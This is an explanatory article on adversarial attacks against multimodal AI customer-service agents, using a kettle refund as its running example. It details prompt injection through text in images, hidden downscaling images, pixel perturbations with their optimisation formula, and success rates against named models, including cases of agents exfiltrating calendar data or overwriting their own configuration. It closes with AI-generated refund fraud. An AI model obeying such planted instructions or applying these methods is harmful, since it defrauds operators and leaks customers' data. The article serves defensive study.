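# Security of multimodal AI systems in customer service against adversarial attacks

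## How multimodal customer service systems work and who attacks them

Many companies now use AI systems to answer customers' questions, look up orders, change subscriptions and pay refunds by chat, e-mail or phone. Such a system is a *service agent*, the company that deploys it is the *operator*, and a person who does the same job is a *human representative*. Most current service agents run on a large language model, a program that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, or fragment of text, from the tokens before it. A *multimodal model* takes in images, sound or video as well as text, and some can also produce them.

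An adversarial attack on a service agent is input designed to get a result the operator would refuse, such as a refund for goods that arrived intact or access to another customer's account. Where an attack can enter and how much harm it can do depend on the path a request takes through the system.

### A refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop opens the chat, uploads a photo of a kettle with a cracked base and asks for her 40 euros back.

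The system first converts the photo into a form a language model can process. In one common design, an *encoder*, a neural network trained on large collections of images, turns the photo into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its features. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe three stages: a separate encoder for each kind of input, a fusion step that combines the resulting vectors into one joint representation, and a decoder that produces the output. Fusion can be as simple as placing the image vectors next to those of the customer's words, or it can be more involved, with the text and image each influencing how the model processes the other.

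Other systems, such as Salesforce's service agent Fin, first convert the photo into text. Sher explains in *How Fin Vision understands images* that a multimodal model turns each picture into a structured text description, which is then added to the conversation. The description may include any writing in the picture, order numbers, error codes and an account of what the picture shows. Fin analyses the latest five images in a conversation and also extracts the text of PDF files. For the kettle, the description might mention a white electric kettle, a crack near the base and the model number on the label. If a handwritten note lay beside the kettle, the description could include its words too.

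The software around the model now combines the operator's instructions (be polite, refund damaged goods within 30 days, refer requests for large sums to a person), a list of the tools the model may use, the conversation so far, and the photo or its description into one input sequence. It also fetches relevant documents and records and adds them before the model answers, a step called *retrieval*. Here it would add the order record, with the price and delivery date, and probably the shop's returns page.

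To issue a refund, the model writes a *tool call*, a short structured text that names the refund function and gives the order number and amount. The model cannot make payments itself, so the surrounding software passes the request to the payment company. Fin uses ordinary web requests for its tool calls. Some only read data, such as an order's status, while others make changes, such as refunds, cancellations and edits to a customer's record. The results stay available to the agent for the rest of the conversation, so the result of one tool call is input to the next step.

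Fin's guide to automated workflows describes almost exactly the kettle case. The agent asks for the order number and fetches the order, and ordinary code checks the date against the return window. The agent then asks the customer to describe or photograph the damage. If it finds the damage confirmed and the sum is below a threshold (the guide suggests $100), it issues the refund without human approval. Above the threshold, it collects the details and hands the case to a human representative. Because code checks the date and the amount, a customer can't change those results by being persuasive. But whether the kettle counts as broken depends on how the model interprets the photo or the customer's description, and for a recent 40-euro order, that interpretation determines whether the refund is issued.

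Finally, the model writes a reply. Some operators check it with a *guard model*, a second model that screens the first model's inputs or outputs, before the software sends it to the chat window. A reply may include more than text. Fin, for example, can attach pictures from the operator's help pages, though it does not generate any.

### The same request by phone

On the phone the customer cannot show the kettle, but much of the rest works as before. The agent asks for the order number, looks it up and, if the policy allows, pays. Her words can reach the model in two ways. In the older design, a speech recognition program transcribes the call, the language model works on the transcript, and a third program reads the reply aloud. In the newer design, the model processes the audio directly and answers in speech. OpenAI offers components for both. Reuters (2026) reported in May that the company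 had introduced GPT-Realtime-Whisper for live speech-to-text and GPT-Realtime-2, which can sustain a long conversation, handle interruptions and make tool calls.

Transcribing a call loses tone, hesitation and background noise. It gives the operator text to screen before the model acts on it, although a manipulated recording may fool the transcription program. A model that takes in sound directly keeps the tone, which vendors present as a selling point. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) advertises voice agents, built on the company's own speech models, that respond to how customers speak as well as to what they say, and that can look up an order and process a refund in the same call. When a model takes in sound directly, a text filter has nothing to inspect unless the operator also produces a transcript, and that transcript may not match what the model took from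 the sound.

The caller may also be software. Grok Bot phones businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for its calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). A synthetic voice alone is therefore no longer a sign of fraud.

### What service agents may do in 2026

Photographs are now ordinary input for customer service systems. Fin (2025) made image reading available to all its customers in March 2025, citing e-mail, Instagram and WhatsApp as channels where people often share pictures. Sher notes that operators cannot switch the feature off, so a company using Fin in chat or e-mail accepts images whether or not it has planned to. Smaller platforms followed. My AskAI's *March 2026 Changelog* (2026) announced the same feature for agents that work inside two common helpdesk programs.

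As customer service AI agents have gained the ability to see, they have also been given more permission to act. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), which announced support for a standard way of connecting models to tools, listed order lookups, refunds and changes to customer records as tasks an agent could do without human involvement. A year later, the company expanded what the agent could do. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the agent now verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates the return address and issues the refund, and that it turns to a person only when the sum exceeds the operator's pre-approved limit or the case calls for human judgment. Voice agents have similar powers. Fin Voice 2, launched in June 2026, can pay a refund or change a subscription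 during the call, according to Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model*.

OpenAI sells Presence, a managed service for voice and chat agents that retrieve information, update systems and complete approved actions. OpenAI says the agents connect to business systems with "scoped permissions". This resembles the security principle of *least privilege*, under which a component gets only the access its current task needs. Each company decides how narrow the scope is, because it sets what the agent can do, when it needs approval and when a person takes over.

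Vendors report that these systems handle large volumes of requests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Fin had more than 8,000 customers and over two million resolutions a week, and by September Salesforce (2026) put its average resolution rate at 76%. OpenAI runs about 75% of its incoming support requests through Presence, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Presence to help enterprises build AI agents* (2026). However, a resolution rate measures finished conversations, which presumably include those in which a fraudster talked the agent into giving a refund.

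Surveys suggest that most deployments have less authority than these products allow. The Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience* (2026) reports figures from the vendor Talkdesk: 98% of organisations use AI somewhere in their dealings with customers, but only 15% combine agents with coordination across departments so that a request can be settled from end to end. That 15% is of more interest to attackers, because deceiving an agent that can make payments yields money rather than the wrong answer they would get from one that only answers questions.

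Rising spending suggests that companies will give customer service AI more authority. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May and found that AI spending had risen 38% while overall budgets rose 2%. But in a separate Gartner (2026) survey, only 24% of service and support leaders could show positive financial returns across their AI uses.

Companies use the same kind of model to write product descriptions, advertisements and marketing e-mails, sometimes from the same product data that the service agent consults. A planted instruction or false record in that data can then affect everyone who opens the page or e-mail, whereas a manipulated service agent misleads one customer at a time.

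### Instructions and data in one sequence

Database software can keep commands separate from data. If someone types a command into the surname field of a web form, a properly written program stores it as a surname. A language model has no such separate field. It receives the refund policy, the customer's complaint, the returns page and the words on a photographed receipt as one sequence, and predicts what comes next from all of them together.

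Developers mark who supplied each part of the input and train models to give the operator's instructions more weight. This helps, but training only makes models tend to behave this way, and they can still fail on input unlike the training examples. Jain and colleagues trace the weakness to the models' ability to follow instructions. That ability is also what makes the models useful, so it is hard to remove the weakness and keep the ability.

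Operators still rely on written instructions. Fin, for example, prompts its vision models not to extract sensitive details from images, such as card numbers or identification data, according to Sher. The same document recommends the feature for account verification, where it reads the name and date of birth from a photographed ID. Both may be reasonable, but nothing outside the model defines when the exception applies.

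Images and sound are harder to screen than text. A filter that inspects the typed message misses words on a label in a photo unless another program extracts them first, and it cannot detect changes to pixel values that involve no words. Developers usually train encoders on large sets of images or sound alone. Jain and colleagues point out that encoders inherit the weaknesses of the models they come from, so a picture made to fool an image classifier may also mislead the encoder inside a service agent. Turning the photo into a text description gives a filter something to inspect, but the picture may already have misled the model that wrote the description. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* that defences mostly address one kind of input at a time.

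### Kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker does | In the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | Makes a small change to an image or sound, computed to alter the model's output while people notice little or nothing | The model reads a photo of an intact kettle as showing a crack |
| Prompt injection | Supplies input that the model should treat as data but obeys as an instruction | The model takes words on a slip of paper in the photo as an order to approve the refund |
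| Indirect prompt injection | Puts such an instruction into content that the person using the system did not write | Retrieval brings a doctored product review into another customer's conversation |
| Jailbreak | Uses input that makes the model produce content its rules forbid | The agent writes abuse under the shop's name |
| Fabricated evidence | Offers a generated or edited photo, video or document as proof of something that did not happen | The customer sends a generated picture of a crack |

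An attacker can win a refund with either a perturbed photo or a fabricated one. The perturbation makes the model misread a photo in which any person would see an undamaged kettle. With a fabricated photo, the model may read the image correctly, and a human representative could be deceived too. Prompt injection and jailbreaks also overlap, since an injected instruction can ask for forbidden content. But an injection that wins a refund need not involve forbidden content, because the injected instruction can lead the agent to make an ordinary tool call.

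Researchers report results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a stated test. The rate means little without a description of the test. The attacker has access to the model's internal parameters in a *white-box* attack but not in a *black-box* attack, and someone using a shop's chat window is usually limited to the latter. That attacker may still build an image using a different model, whose parameters are accessible, and hope that it works on the shop's model. This is called *transfer* when it succeeds, and Jiang and colleagues describe several attacks that rely on it. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. A defence tested only against older attacks may look much stronger than it is.

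Of the 65 studies for which Jain and colleagues tabulate results, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. Operators of phone agents therefore have much less published work to go by than operators whose systems accept photos. Of the 65 studies, 36 use black-box conditions and 16 use white-box access.

### Who attacks, and from where

The attackers closest to the system are customers, who control all the messages, photos, receipts and speech they send it. They usually want financial gain through a refund, discount or replacement, and their claims arrive among thousands of honest ones that look the same. Some instead want forbidden content, perhaps for an embarrassing screenshot. Others could try to disrupt the service. Jiang and colleagues summarise a published attack that uses barely visible changes to an image to make a model write very long responses, which uses up the operator's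 computing time and slows the service.

An outsider may also attack a customer by posing as her to the service agent, to gain access to her account or to data such as her address and order history. The defenses are *authentication*, which establishes who is asking, and *authorization*, which decides whether that person may have what they ask for. In the identity workflow that Fin suggests, the agent asks for details such as an e-mail address, the last four digits of a payment card and a date of birth, compares them with the customer's record, and passes the case to a person after a set number of failures. An attacker who has bought leaked customer data may know all three. If he gets through, the operator's software has worked as designed, and the real customer bears the loss even though she took no part in the conversation.

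In the third position, the attacker is an outsider who never talks to the agent. He plants content where the operator's systems will pick it up, such as in a product review, an email to the support address, or a document that somebody later adds to the help pages. The content reaches the model when the system retrieves it, possibly during a chat with an honest customer. Often the aim is *exfiltration*, getting private data out of the system to the attacker, which requires an agent that can reach the data and a way to send it out, such as a link in a reply or a tool that sends email. He may also aim to disrupt the service or to make the agent produce forbidden content under the operator's name. A planted review can do little through an agent that sees only opening hours and delivery prices, but it may be enough to send customer records to the attacker if the agent also has access to those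 records and an email tool.

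## Images and documents that carry hidden instructions

A customer can give the model an instruction through a photo uploaded to a service agent. He can write the instruction in the picture as ordinary text, arrange the pixels so that the text appears only after the operator's software shrinks the picture, or change the colour values by small, computed amounts that contain no words. These methods require very different knowledge of the system, and their success rates on the commercial models that operators use differ even more.

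### Text written in the picture

This attack became possible once multimodal models could read text in images. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried adding written prompts to images, but this failed on both open models they tested, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Later models read well enough for it to work. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes tests with a photo of a tiger that carried an instruction not to describe it, and reports that larger open models followed such instructions better than small ones.

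An instruction in an image can fail because the model cannot make out the words, or because it reads them and refuses. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, separated these two causes by testing four models, including GPT-4o and Claude, at twelve font sizes. The attack succeeded more often when the vector computed from the picture was close to the vector computed from the same words as plain text. Refusal probably protects a shop less than it protects a general chatbot. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) measured how often models complied with harmful requests shown as images. Safety training teaches models to decline such requests, but a request to refund a kettle is part of a shop agent's normal work.

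It is harder to make a model act on instructions in an image when the user's typed request is about something else. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three commercial models, using 100 document images, each paired with an ordinary question about its contents. The model had a tool and was told to call it only if the user's request required it. The attacker could alter only the image. An attack counted as a success only if the model issued the attacker's tool call with the correct function name and arguments, in the format that software would execute. Merely describing the call did not count.

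Stating the attacker's goal in plain language in an image rarely worked. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may treat words in a document as content to report on rather than as instructions to follow. Their method puts the output the attacker wants in the image and asks the model to begin its reply with it. The model can then include this output and still answer the user's question.

They then searched for better wording over up to 50 rounds. In each round, a second model proposed 32 versions, a judge model scored the target's responses from 1 to 10, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. This allowed up to 1,600 attempts per image. The attacker only needs to be able to send images and read the replies, and doesn't need access to the model's parameters. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

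| Image the model received | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's wish in plain language | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Wanted output spelled out, before any search | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| Best wording after the search | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Same, in letters 8 pixels high | 7 | 5 | 76 |
| Same, in letters that almost match their background | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Same, recompressed as a low-quality JPEG | 24 | 21 | 65 |
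| Same, after halving the resolution and scaling back up | 25 | 4 | 57 |
| Wording moved to another document and question | – | 30 | 56 |
| Wording found on Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 20 | 39 |

Nearly all of the success against Claude and GPT-5.5 came from the search. Successful attacks on Claude took a median of 17 rounds, while half of those on Gemini needed only one. On GPT-5.5, the same line worked 47% of the time at the top of the page but never in the middle.

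The rows on small and faint lettering indicate whether an attacker can hide instructions from people but still get a model to follow them. This mostly fails on Claude and GPT-5.5, which tend not to read or act on lettering that a person would overlook. Gemini, however, followed near-invisible text almost as often as plain text. Unless an operator has tested the particular model it uses, it therefore cannot assume that a human representative looking at the picture would notice an instruction.

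Chen and colleagues also used the method to extract private data. They placed an invented person's details, such as health conditions and financial events, in the operator's instructions and told the model not to reveal them. Altered images got the requested detail out of Claude in 90% of cases and out of the other two models in 99%. In a shop, the equivalent data would be anything the software adds to the model's input, such as the internal refund limit or a fraud warning on the account.

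PDFs can also hide instructions, because they can store text that isn't visible on the page, such as white letters on a white background or text underneath a scanned image. Fin extracts text from PDFs, and programs that do this usually collect the characters whatever their colour or size, so an instruction invisible on the page reaches the model as legible text. The low figures for faint lettering don't apply here, because Chen and colleagues tested images of pages, not extracted text.

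### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

Phone photos are large, and many systems shrink them before passing them to the model. Each pixel of the smaller picture represents a block of pixels in the original. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and discards the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels the program copies can control what the smaller picture shows.

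Take a picture nine pixels wide and nine high, with dots for light pixels and # for dark ones. The program reduces it to three by three by keeping the middle pixel of each block:

```
Full size               After shrinking

. . . . . . . . .
. # . . # . . # .           # # #
. . . . . . . . .           . # .
. . . . . . . . .           . # .
. . . . # . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . # . . . .
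. . . . . . . . .
```

The full-size picture has five dark specks among its 81 pixels. In the reduced version, those five make up more than half of the picture and form a T. In a photo with millions of pixels, specks scattered across a shadow or a rough surface can pass for camera noise, even though the reduced version shows a sentence.

A program that averaged all nine pixels of each block would nearly erase the T. On a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, one black pixel and eight white ones average 227, a very light grey. Many programs do something in between, such as bicubic shrinking, which calculates each new pixel from 16 neighbouring originals and gives some of them much more weight than others. If the picture shrinks eightfold in each direction without extra smoothing, those 16 are only a quarter of the 64 pixels in the block. An attacker can concentrate changes on the few pixels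 with the most weight.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated attacks that hide an instruction in a picture so that it appears when the system shrinks the picture. In the security firm's most serious demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, and the hidden instruction made the model send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's e-mail address. The model did not ask the user first because the connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, was set to approve every tool call automatically. The firm also demonstrated the attack on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the agent product Genspark. It did not publish success rates.

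An attacker has to tailor the picture to the program that shrinks it. These programs differ in method, smoothing and alignment, so Trail of Bits first had to identify what each product used, with test pictures of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges that each program distorts differently. A shop's chat window doesn't send the shrunken picture back, so a customer would have to infer the method from the agent's replies, or already know which product the shop runs and have worked out its method elsewhere.

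Feedback from the model can replace some of that knowledge. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) adjusted their images based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses and reported 84.5% success, compared with 32.1% for images they did not adjust.

Shrinking an image can make hidden text readable to a model, and how often this happens can depend heavily on the final size. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to blend lettering into textures such as foliage and woven fabric. They asked four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, what text they could see. In 58.75% of cases, the model missed the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it when the image was shrunk to 64 by 64. The rate was 17.68% at 128 by 128 and 5.60% at 336 by 336.

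When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages and let two agents browse them, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction 68% of the time but took a relevant action in only 4% of cases, against 2.3% in the baseline condition. This version of the attack is a poor fit for the kettle shop because it relies on shrinking the picture to 64 pixels wide, which is too small for an agent that has to find a crack near the base of a kettle and perhaps read the model number on the label. The Trail of Bits version, built for one particular program, does not need the picture to be shrunk so much.

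Concealment also adds little in the automated refund workflow. The trick shows a person one picture and the model another, but no person looks at the photo before the money goes out. A dishonest customer gains from the disguise only if a human representative reviews the case. The disguise is more useful to an attacker when the person who uploads the picture is the victim, such as an honest customer who passes on an image from a stranger.

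### Changes to the pixels that contain no words

An adversarial perturbation needs no lettering. The attacker treats the photo as a long list of numbers and looks for small changes to them that make the output he wants more likely. Jain and colleagues give the general form of this search, which for a single image and its accompanying text comes to:

```
choose δ to minimise   L( F(x + δ, p), t )
subject to             |δᵢ| ≤ ε   for every i
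```

*x* is the original photo, with three colour values for each pixel, and δ is the list of changes, one for each colour value. *p* is the text that accompanies the photo, which consists of the operator's instructions and the customer's message. *F* is the model, which takes the changed photo and the text and assigns probabilities to possible outputs. *t* is the attacker's target output, for example the text of a refund call.

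The loss, *L*, measures how far the model is from producing the target, *t*. It is usually the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the target's tokens. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. A low loss therefore means the model is likely to write exactly what the attacker wants.

The second line keeps the change small by preventing any colour value from moving by more than ε. Researchers often set ε to 16/255, which lets a mid-grey value of 128 become anything from 112 to 144. A bound that instead limits how many values change, but not by how much, produces something more like a sticker on the photo.

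The attacker uses a gradient to choose the changes, because a 12-megapixel photo has 36 million colour values and trying out changes one at a time would take far too long. The gradient lists, for every value in the photo, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how strongly. One calculation backwards through the network produces the whole list. The attacker moves all the values a little in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. This is a white-box method because the calculation requires the model's internal parameters.

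In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered images to carry hidden instructions to LLaVA and PandaGPT, with no limit on the size of the change. One image made PandaGPT reply with a phishing message. Others made the model state an instruction in its first answer, such as to talk like a pirate. That answer stayed in the conversation, so the model kept following the instruction in later replies while still answering questions about the image correctly. They did the same with sound recordings. These were proofs of concept on small models, with no success rates, but they showed that an image could carry an instruction without visible text.

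*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CrossMPI, a method that tries to change which question the model answers. Many earlier perturbations changed what the model saw but left it answering the user's question. In one experiment, the user asks whether the image shows any cutlery, and the attack succeeds if the model responds as though asked about the animal in the picture and names a sheep.

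Yang and colleagues add a second term to the loss that pulls the model's internal values towards those it would compute for the attacker's own picture and question. They apply this term in the middle layers of the network, where their measurements suggest the model combines information from the image and text. They also optimise over several altered copies of the image, such as scaled, rotated and blurred ones, so that the effect does not depend on one exact version.

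Yang and colleagues' main result is an average attack success rate of 66.36% on models other than the one used to build the image. The average covers six open models and three image collections, and for each target it uses whichever source model worked best, which an outsider could find only by testing. Most of the six, such as BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, are old by current standards. On the most recent, Qwen2.5-VL, the rate was between 13% and 29%, even with images built on its direct predecessor. The researchers tested no commercial model, and they assumed that the attacker knows the user's exact question in advance. With full access to the model under attack, the success rate was 99.24%.

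Chen and colleagues tested perturbed images on commercial models, using two published methods and a stronger one of their own. Their method optimised each image against three recent open models at once, with no limit on how much the image could change. Their method and one of the published methods never produced the attacker's exact tool call or the private detail on any model. The other published method had a 10% success rate for tool calls on Gemini 3.1 Pro and at most 1% on everything else.

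An image that triggers a tool call in one model may fail on another, possibly because the attack has to produce a specific text. An attack on an image classifier with a thousand categories only has to produce one of a thousand answers. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁵⁰ different texts of 30 tokens, and a single wrong token can make a tool call useless. Small differences in how two models split text or format a conversation may be enough to cause that error.

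This is strong evidence against perturbations as a way to dictate a precise command to a closed model. It is weaker evidence against their use for an easier goal, such as getting money for an intact kettle. The customer doesn't need to control the wording of the tool call, because the agent will write it once it identifies the kettle as cracked. Making a model detect a nonexistent crack is closer to making it detect a sheep than to dictating a command, and the transfer rates for the sheep on open models were well above zero. However, a customer with that aim can simply send a generated picture of a broken kettle.

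### What a customer can do through the chat window

Attackers in laboratory tests usually know more about the system than a customer does. A customer who uses a perturbed image must rely on it transferring from the model it was built on to the company's model, and the upload service may recompress or resize it first. In one of the three collections, CrossMPI images that had worked every time on the model used to build them worked only 13% of the time on that model after JPEG compression at quality 75, an ordinary setting. Instructions written as text in the image survived compression better. Low-quality compression roughly halved their success rate on Claude and GPT-5.5 and left it at 65% on Gemini.

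The attacker also doesn't know the operator's instructions, which are part of *p* in the formula. An attacker who guesses them wrongly optimises for a conversation that won't happen. Text attacks are again less affected. When Chen and colleagues moved a successful wording to a different document with a different question, it kept about two thirds of its success rate. They did not vary the tool or the operator's instructions in the same way, so the loss in a real shop could be larger.

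A customer can test hidden instructions without sending the shop 1,600 photos of the same kettle, which someone would notice. If he knows or guesses which commercial model the shop uses, he can rent access to it, give it a plausible set of shop instructions and search there for a wording that works. Even a wording found on another company's model worked on GPT-5.5 in 20% of cases and on Gemini in 39%.

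Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a shop's chat because the attacker controlled both the picture and the typed message. The target was a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connected to a public chat channel and warned not to obey outsiders. The attacker tried to make it overwrite one of its own configuration files. Typed messages alone never succeeded when the agent ran on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a picture raised the rates to 90% and 100% respectively. One of the resulting images also worked against a real installation. OpenClaw's instructions are public, unlike a shop's, but the result shows that defences that stop typed attacks may fail once the agent accepts images.

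Developers' own tests suggest that newer models resist injection much better. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave far lower rates. The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 were more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injections rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

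These figures cover prompt injection in general, not text in uploaded photos specifically, and a test with 15 attempts is much easier than one with 1,600. They still give good reason to think that the 47% Chen and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 4.7 would be lower on its successors. An operator that keeps using an older or cheaper model does not get this benefit.

For the kettle shop, text in the picture is the most practical of the three methods. The attacker needs only a slip of paper or a basic image editor, not the model's parameters or the details of the shrinking program, and wording that works on one model has a fair chance of working on another. In the document experiments, the model had to call a tool that had nothing to do with the user's question. Here, the customer has openly asked for a refund and the agent has a refund tool, so the words in the photo only have to sway the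 agent's judgement about whether the kettle is damaged. That looks easier than the attack in the document experiments, though none of the experiments measured it.

An attack's chance of success depends partly on the agent's design. Where one model describes the photo and another decides on the refund, as in Fin, a perturbation has to mislead the first model in a way that carries over into its written description. Text written in the image can reach the second model more easily, because an accurate description may quote it. Chen and colleagues placed their images directly in the user's turn. They expect the attack to be weaker when the image arrives as a tool result, though they did not test this, because developers train models to give tool results less authority.

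Whichever method the customer uses, ordinary code still checks the date and the amount, so each successful attack costs this shop 40 euros. If a human representative opens the file, instructions to the model written across a photo are hard to explain away and easier to spot than a convincing fake of a cracked base.

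## Fabricated photographs and documents in refund and claims handling

A dishonest customer who wants a 40-euro refund for an intact kettle can have an image generator add a crack to a photo of it and submit the result. This requires no hidden instructions or computed pixel changes. The model correctly detects a crack near the base in the picture, and the agent applies the refund policy as written. The only error is assuming that the photo shows the kettle's actual condition.

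Defences against prompt injection do not help against a faked photo of a cracked kettle, because the picture contains no command for the model to ignore. A model with better vision will only report the false crack more reliably. The operator needs information about the kettle from a source other than the photo. Forged receipts and courier records also have to be checked against outside information.

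### Why a photo can be enough

Shops accept photos because inspecting goods is expensive. Return shipping, sorting and checking can cost more than a cheap item is worth, and spoiled fruit is not worth returning, so many sellers refund the money and let the customer keep the goods. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 platforms, including Amazon, eBay and Walmart, and found that all of them grant some refunds without a return. Eligibility often depends on price. On Chinese platforms, software approves many claims that stay under a price limit or contain certain keywords. One platform worker said that claims of up to 20 yuan, about 2.50 euros, are generally approved straight away, and another described refunds paid automatically based on two pictures.

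Customers made fraudulent damage claims before generative AI, but each method had a drawback. A photo copied from a review site might turn up in a reverse image search, and convincing editing took skill. Deliberately breaking the product produced a genuine photo but left the customer with a broken product. With an image generator, a customer can create a new picture for every claim and keep the undamaged product to use or sell.

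If a shop accepts only one in ten such claims, an attacker claiming for a 40-euro kettle still earns almost 4 euros per attempt on average, because the picture costs next to nothing. He loses little from a refusal unless the shop closes his account or goes to the police. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a man in Hunan province who sent generated pictures of rot and mould on durians and other expensive fruit, collected refunds without returning anything, and sold the fruit. He did this with more than 100 orders, worth over 16,000 yuan (about 2,000 euros) in total, and a court convicted him of fraud.

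### What Chinese merchants and platform workers report

The most detailed account of how this fraud works is a June 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. They interviewed 17 people who handle complaints for merchants and 13 who handle them for platforms, with one person in both groups. The interviews can't show how common the fraud is, and they leave out fakes that nobody noticed.

The researchers divide the attacks into four phases. In the first, before anything ships, organised groups register many accounts with grey-market phone numbers and use generative AI to give them plausible profiles and histories, so that screening software classifies them as ordinary shoppers. The groups exploit coupons and shipping subsidies as well as refunds.

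In the dispute phase, the customer submits the false evidence. Interviewees had seen faked photos of mould on durians, cracks along the edges of shoes, a phone case snapped in two, and a red product recoloured pink to support a claim that the shop had sent the wrong item. Some customers also forged chat records in which the merchant agreed to a refund. One merchant found that the same doctored photo had been used in claims against four shops.

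In the logistics phase, requiring customers to return the goods doesn't necessarily prevent fraud, because platforms often issue the refund before the merchant has opened the parcel. A customer can return a counterfeit, or mail the real product and have the carrier bring it back once the refund arrives. In the last phase, communication, customers threaten to publish the fake picture in a review, or persuade a merchant to pay them privately and then claim a second refund on the platform. Many merchants give in because a bad review can cost them more than several sales.

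Staff check claims mostly by asking whether the damage is physically plausible. One merchant rejected a claim about a detached zip because it was sewn in and could not have come off a new garment. Staff also enlarge the picture in Photoshop, consult colleagues, check the file's metadata (the recorded device and time), search for earlier copies of the picture, and ask for a video or another angle. Software often screens the claim first, using the customer's history.

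These checks fail partly for lack of tools. Several interviewees relied on general AI models that they did not trust, and one merchant's detection tool mainly looked for watermarks, so it found nothing once these were removed. Some platforms' chatbots could not analyse pictures at all, and others mistook a generated picture for evidence of an ordinary quality problem. The rules also favour paying claims. One platform worker said staff approve a claim by default if they cannot find a fault in it, and merchants lose ranking if they reply too slowly.

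The larger obstacle is that proving fraud takes more effort than the product is worth. A fruit seller who earns about one yuan per order cannot spend an hour documenting a case, and has no photo of the fruit as it arrived. Twelve of the 17 merchants described this problem. Even a merchant who spots the fake may lose. 肖 reports a case in which a clothes seller agreed to refund a customer on the condition that the customer first cut up the garment. The customer sent a photo in which the cuts were suspiciously regular and the bow was missing, then withdrew the claim when the seller pointed out these signs of fakery. The customer applied again the next day, and the platform paid the refund.

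### Cases elsewhere, and how common they are

Western retailers describe similar attempts, though far fewer of them. In *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (Modern Retail, 2026), republished by Digiday, the head of the bedding company Boll & Branch recalls a customer who sent photos of torn sheets. The tear did not look like torn cotton, and one picture carried an AI watermark. Staff asked the customer to show the damage on a video call and never heard back. A review of recent tickets found a handful of other pictures that looked AI-generated, and he thinks some fakes probably got through.

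Bogg, which makes moulded plastic bags, received a photo of a bag with twisted straps and then the same photo with a rip added. The company sees such cases a couple of times a month. Companies that sell return and fraud-prevention services told the same outlet that customers also submit AI-generated shipping receipts and police reports.

Sellers may use the method against customers too. IBTimes UK's *Airbnb Traveller Hit With A$1,700 Damage Claim* (2026) describes a host who claimed that amount from a guest using a photo of a toilet that the host had allegedly generated. Airbnb eventually rejected the claim. An agent that settles disputes between users can therefore harm an honest person by accepting a fake photo, as well as by rejecting a real one.

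Most figures on the scale of the problem come from companies with a commercial interest in it. Yofi, a fraud-prevention vendor, says it used to see occasional cases and now sees them daily across the merchants it serves. The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns, a returns company, estimate that about 14% of all retail returns are fraudulent, but that figure covers every kind of fraud, and experts cited by Digiday say generated images are not yet the most popular kind. Practical Ecommerce reports that it has seen no reliable U.S. figures on how much refund fraud involves AI.

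### How well people and models recognise fakes

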